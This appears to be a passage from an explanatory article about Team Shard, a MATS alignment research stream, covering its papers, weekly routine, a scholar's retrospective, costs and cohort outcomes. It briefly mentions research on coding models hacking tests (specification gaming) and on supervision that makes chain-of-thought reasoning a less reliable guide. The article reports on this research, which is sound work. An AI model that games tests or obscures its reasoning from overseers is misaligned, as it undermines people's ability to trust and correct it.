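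Lee and colleagues do not use shard theory to explain the method. Their finding does fit Turner's earlier argument about values, that two systems can behave alike for different reasons and then respond differently to new conditions. Here the models differed in how easily they regained an ability, which researchers could measure. Nobody has shown the same thing for two models that act alike because of different values, as the argument about shards requires.

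Turner's page about the team lists two more recent papers. "Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought" concerns the risk that judging a model only by its final answers could make its written reasoning a less reliable guide to how it reached them. This matters for Team Shard's hope in 2022 of watching a model's values at work in its reasoning. "Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming without Modifying the Specification", from the summer 2025 cohort, aims, as its title indicates, to reduce behaviour such as the coding models' test hacking without correcting the specification itself. Both papers address problems familiar to language model researchers generally, and neither has "shard" in its title.

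### A week on the team

Alex Cloud, who had led the gradient routing project as a mentee, became Turner's co-mentor for the following cohort. According to the team's page, Turner meets each scholar for about 45 minutes a week, everyone has lunch together once a week, and meetings with Cloud are sporadic. Turner and Cloud promised weekly meetings with both mentors in their recruitment post for summer 2026. MATS lists a strong preference for Berkeley for the stream.

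The recruitment pages also include testimonials from former scholars, who praise the team's calm, its ambition and the confidence it gave them. These are weak evidence about the typical experience, because the team has no reason to publish complaints on pages meant to attract applicants. None of the testimonials mentions shard theory, the idea the team is named after.

Boyd Kane's *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* (2026) gives a more detailed account of working on the team from January to March 2026. Kane, too, strongly recommends the programme, but describes its drawbacks. Most participants worked 10 to 12 hours on weekdays and several more at weekends. Kane's team spent about five of its twelve weeks exploring ideas with small experiments before choosing a project, while most other teams seemed to spend two weeks at most.

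The week centered on a Thursday morning meeting, where scholars had just under an hour to present experiments and plan new ones with the mentors. Kane found these meetings extremely valuable and sometimes "a little soul-crushing", because a mentor could see at once that a full day's work was doomed from the start. Scholars received this criticism within days of doing the work, whereas most critics on LessWrong see a project only after its authors have written it up.

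Conversation outside the meetings also helped. Over dinner with other participants, Kane learned that people elsewhere were already pursuing two of the ideas Kane had been considering. This wasn't secret, but probably nobody had put it online. A forum can't easily replace such conversations, because researchers have little reason to publish lists of their unfinished projects.

Before the programme, Kane had assumed that a salary would be enough to pay for experiments like these, but later concluded that serious work mostly needs funding. MATS budgeted $1,000 per person per week for computing, or $24,000 over twelve weeks for Kane and a teammate, and they asked for $3,000 more. A few participants working on reinforcement learning spent more than $40,000 in three months. Shard theory's predictions are mostly about reinforcement learning, so these costs are a serious barrier for anyone who wants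 to test them from home.

### What cohorts produce

After the ten-week main MATS programme, some scholars continue for four months in an extension. Thirty-six scholars took part in the extension that began in April 2024. About 45 percent worked from an office in London, 11 percent from Berkeley and 45 percent remotely.

About three quarters of the cohort published a paper, a forum post or code. MATS also reports that about 57 percent of the cohort published a peer-reviewed paper, although another of its summaries could mean 57 percent of those who published anything, which would be 43 percent of the whole cohort. Many scholars said the extension was often the only stage in which they produced work that outsiders could assess. They found ideas and collaborators during the main programme. For this cohort, at least, much of the publishable work came after the most intensive period together,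 when nearly half the authors were working remotely.

Only 18 people answered a follow-up five months later. Eleven of them (61 percent) were working full-time on AI safety, and three (17 percent) had no job. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and then did so. By contrast, Team Shard's page lists two members of the next cohort, Cloud and Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, who went to Anthropic. A typical applicant to MATS shouldn't expect the same outcome.

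In one MATS evaluation of 56 scholars, mentors thought 77 percent could write a first-author paper for a top conference and 41 percent could get an offer from an AI company's safety team. These are opinions about potential, from mentors who have some stake in the answer. None of the figures compares scholars with similar applicants whom MATS turned down, so they can't show how much of the output would have existed without the program.

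### The stream in late 2026

When Kane joined the team, Turner still worked at Google DeepMind. By late 2026, MATS listed him as an independent researcher working on "training invariants into model behavior", which presumably means making some properties of a model's behaviour hold in every situation. If so, this is nearly the opposite of studying values whose influence depends on context. His profile mentions shard theory among his past work.

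The stream still invites applicants to formalize the theory. Its page says the time "seems ripe" to give shard theory a firmer mathematical footing and refers them to a comment for initial thoughts. This invitation comes second, after the search for new techniques, and the page lists machine learning engineering, strong programming and the ability to write a paper as ideal qualifications. The team would welcome an applicant who wanted to work on the theory, but it is mainly recruiting people to run experiments.
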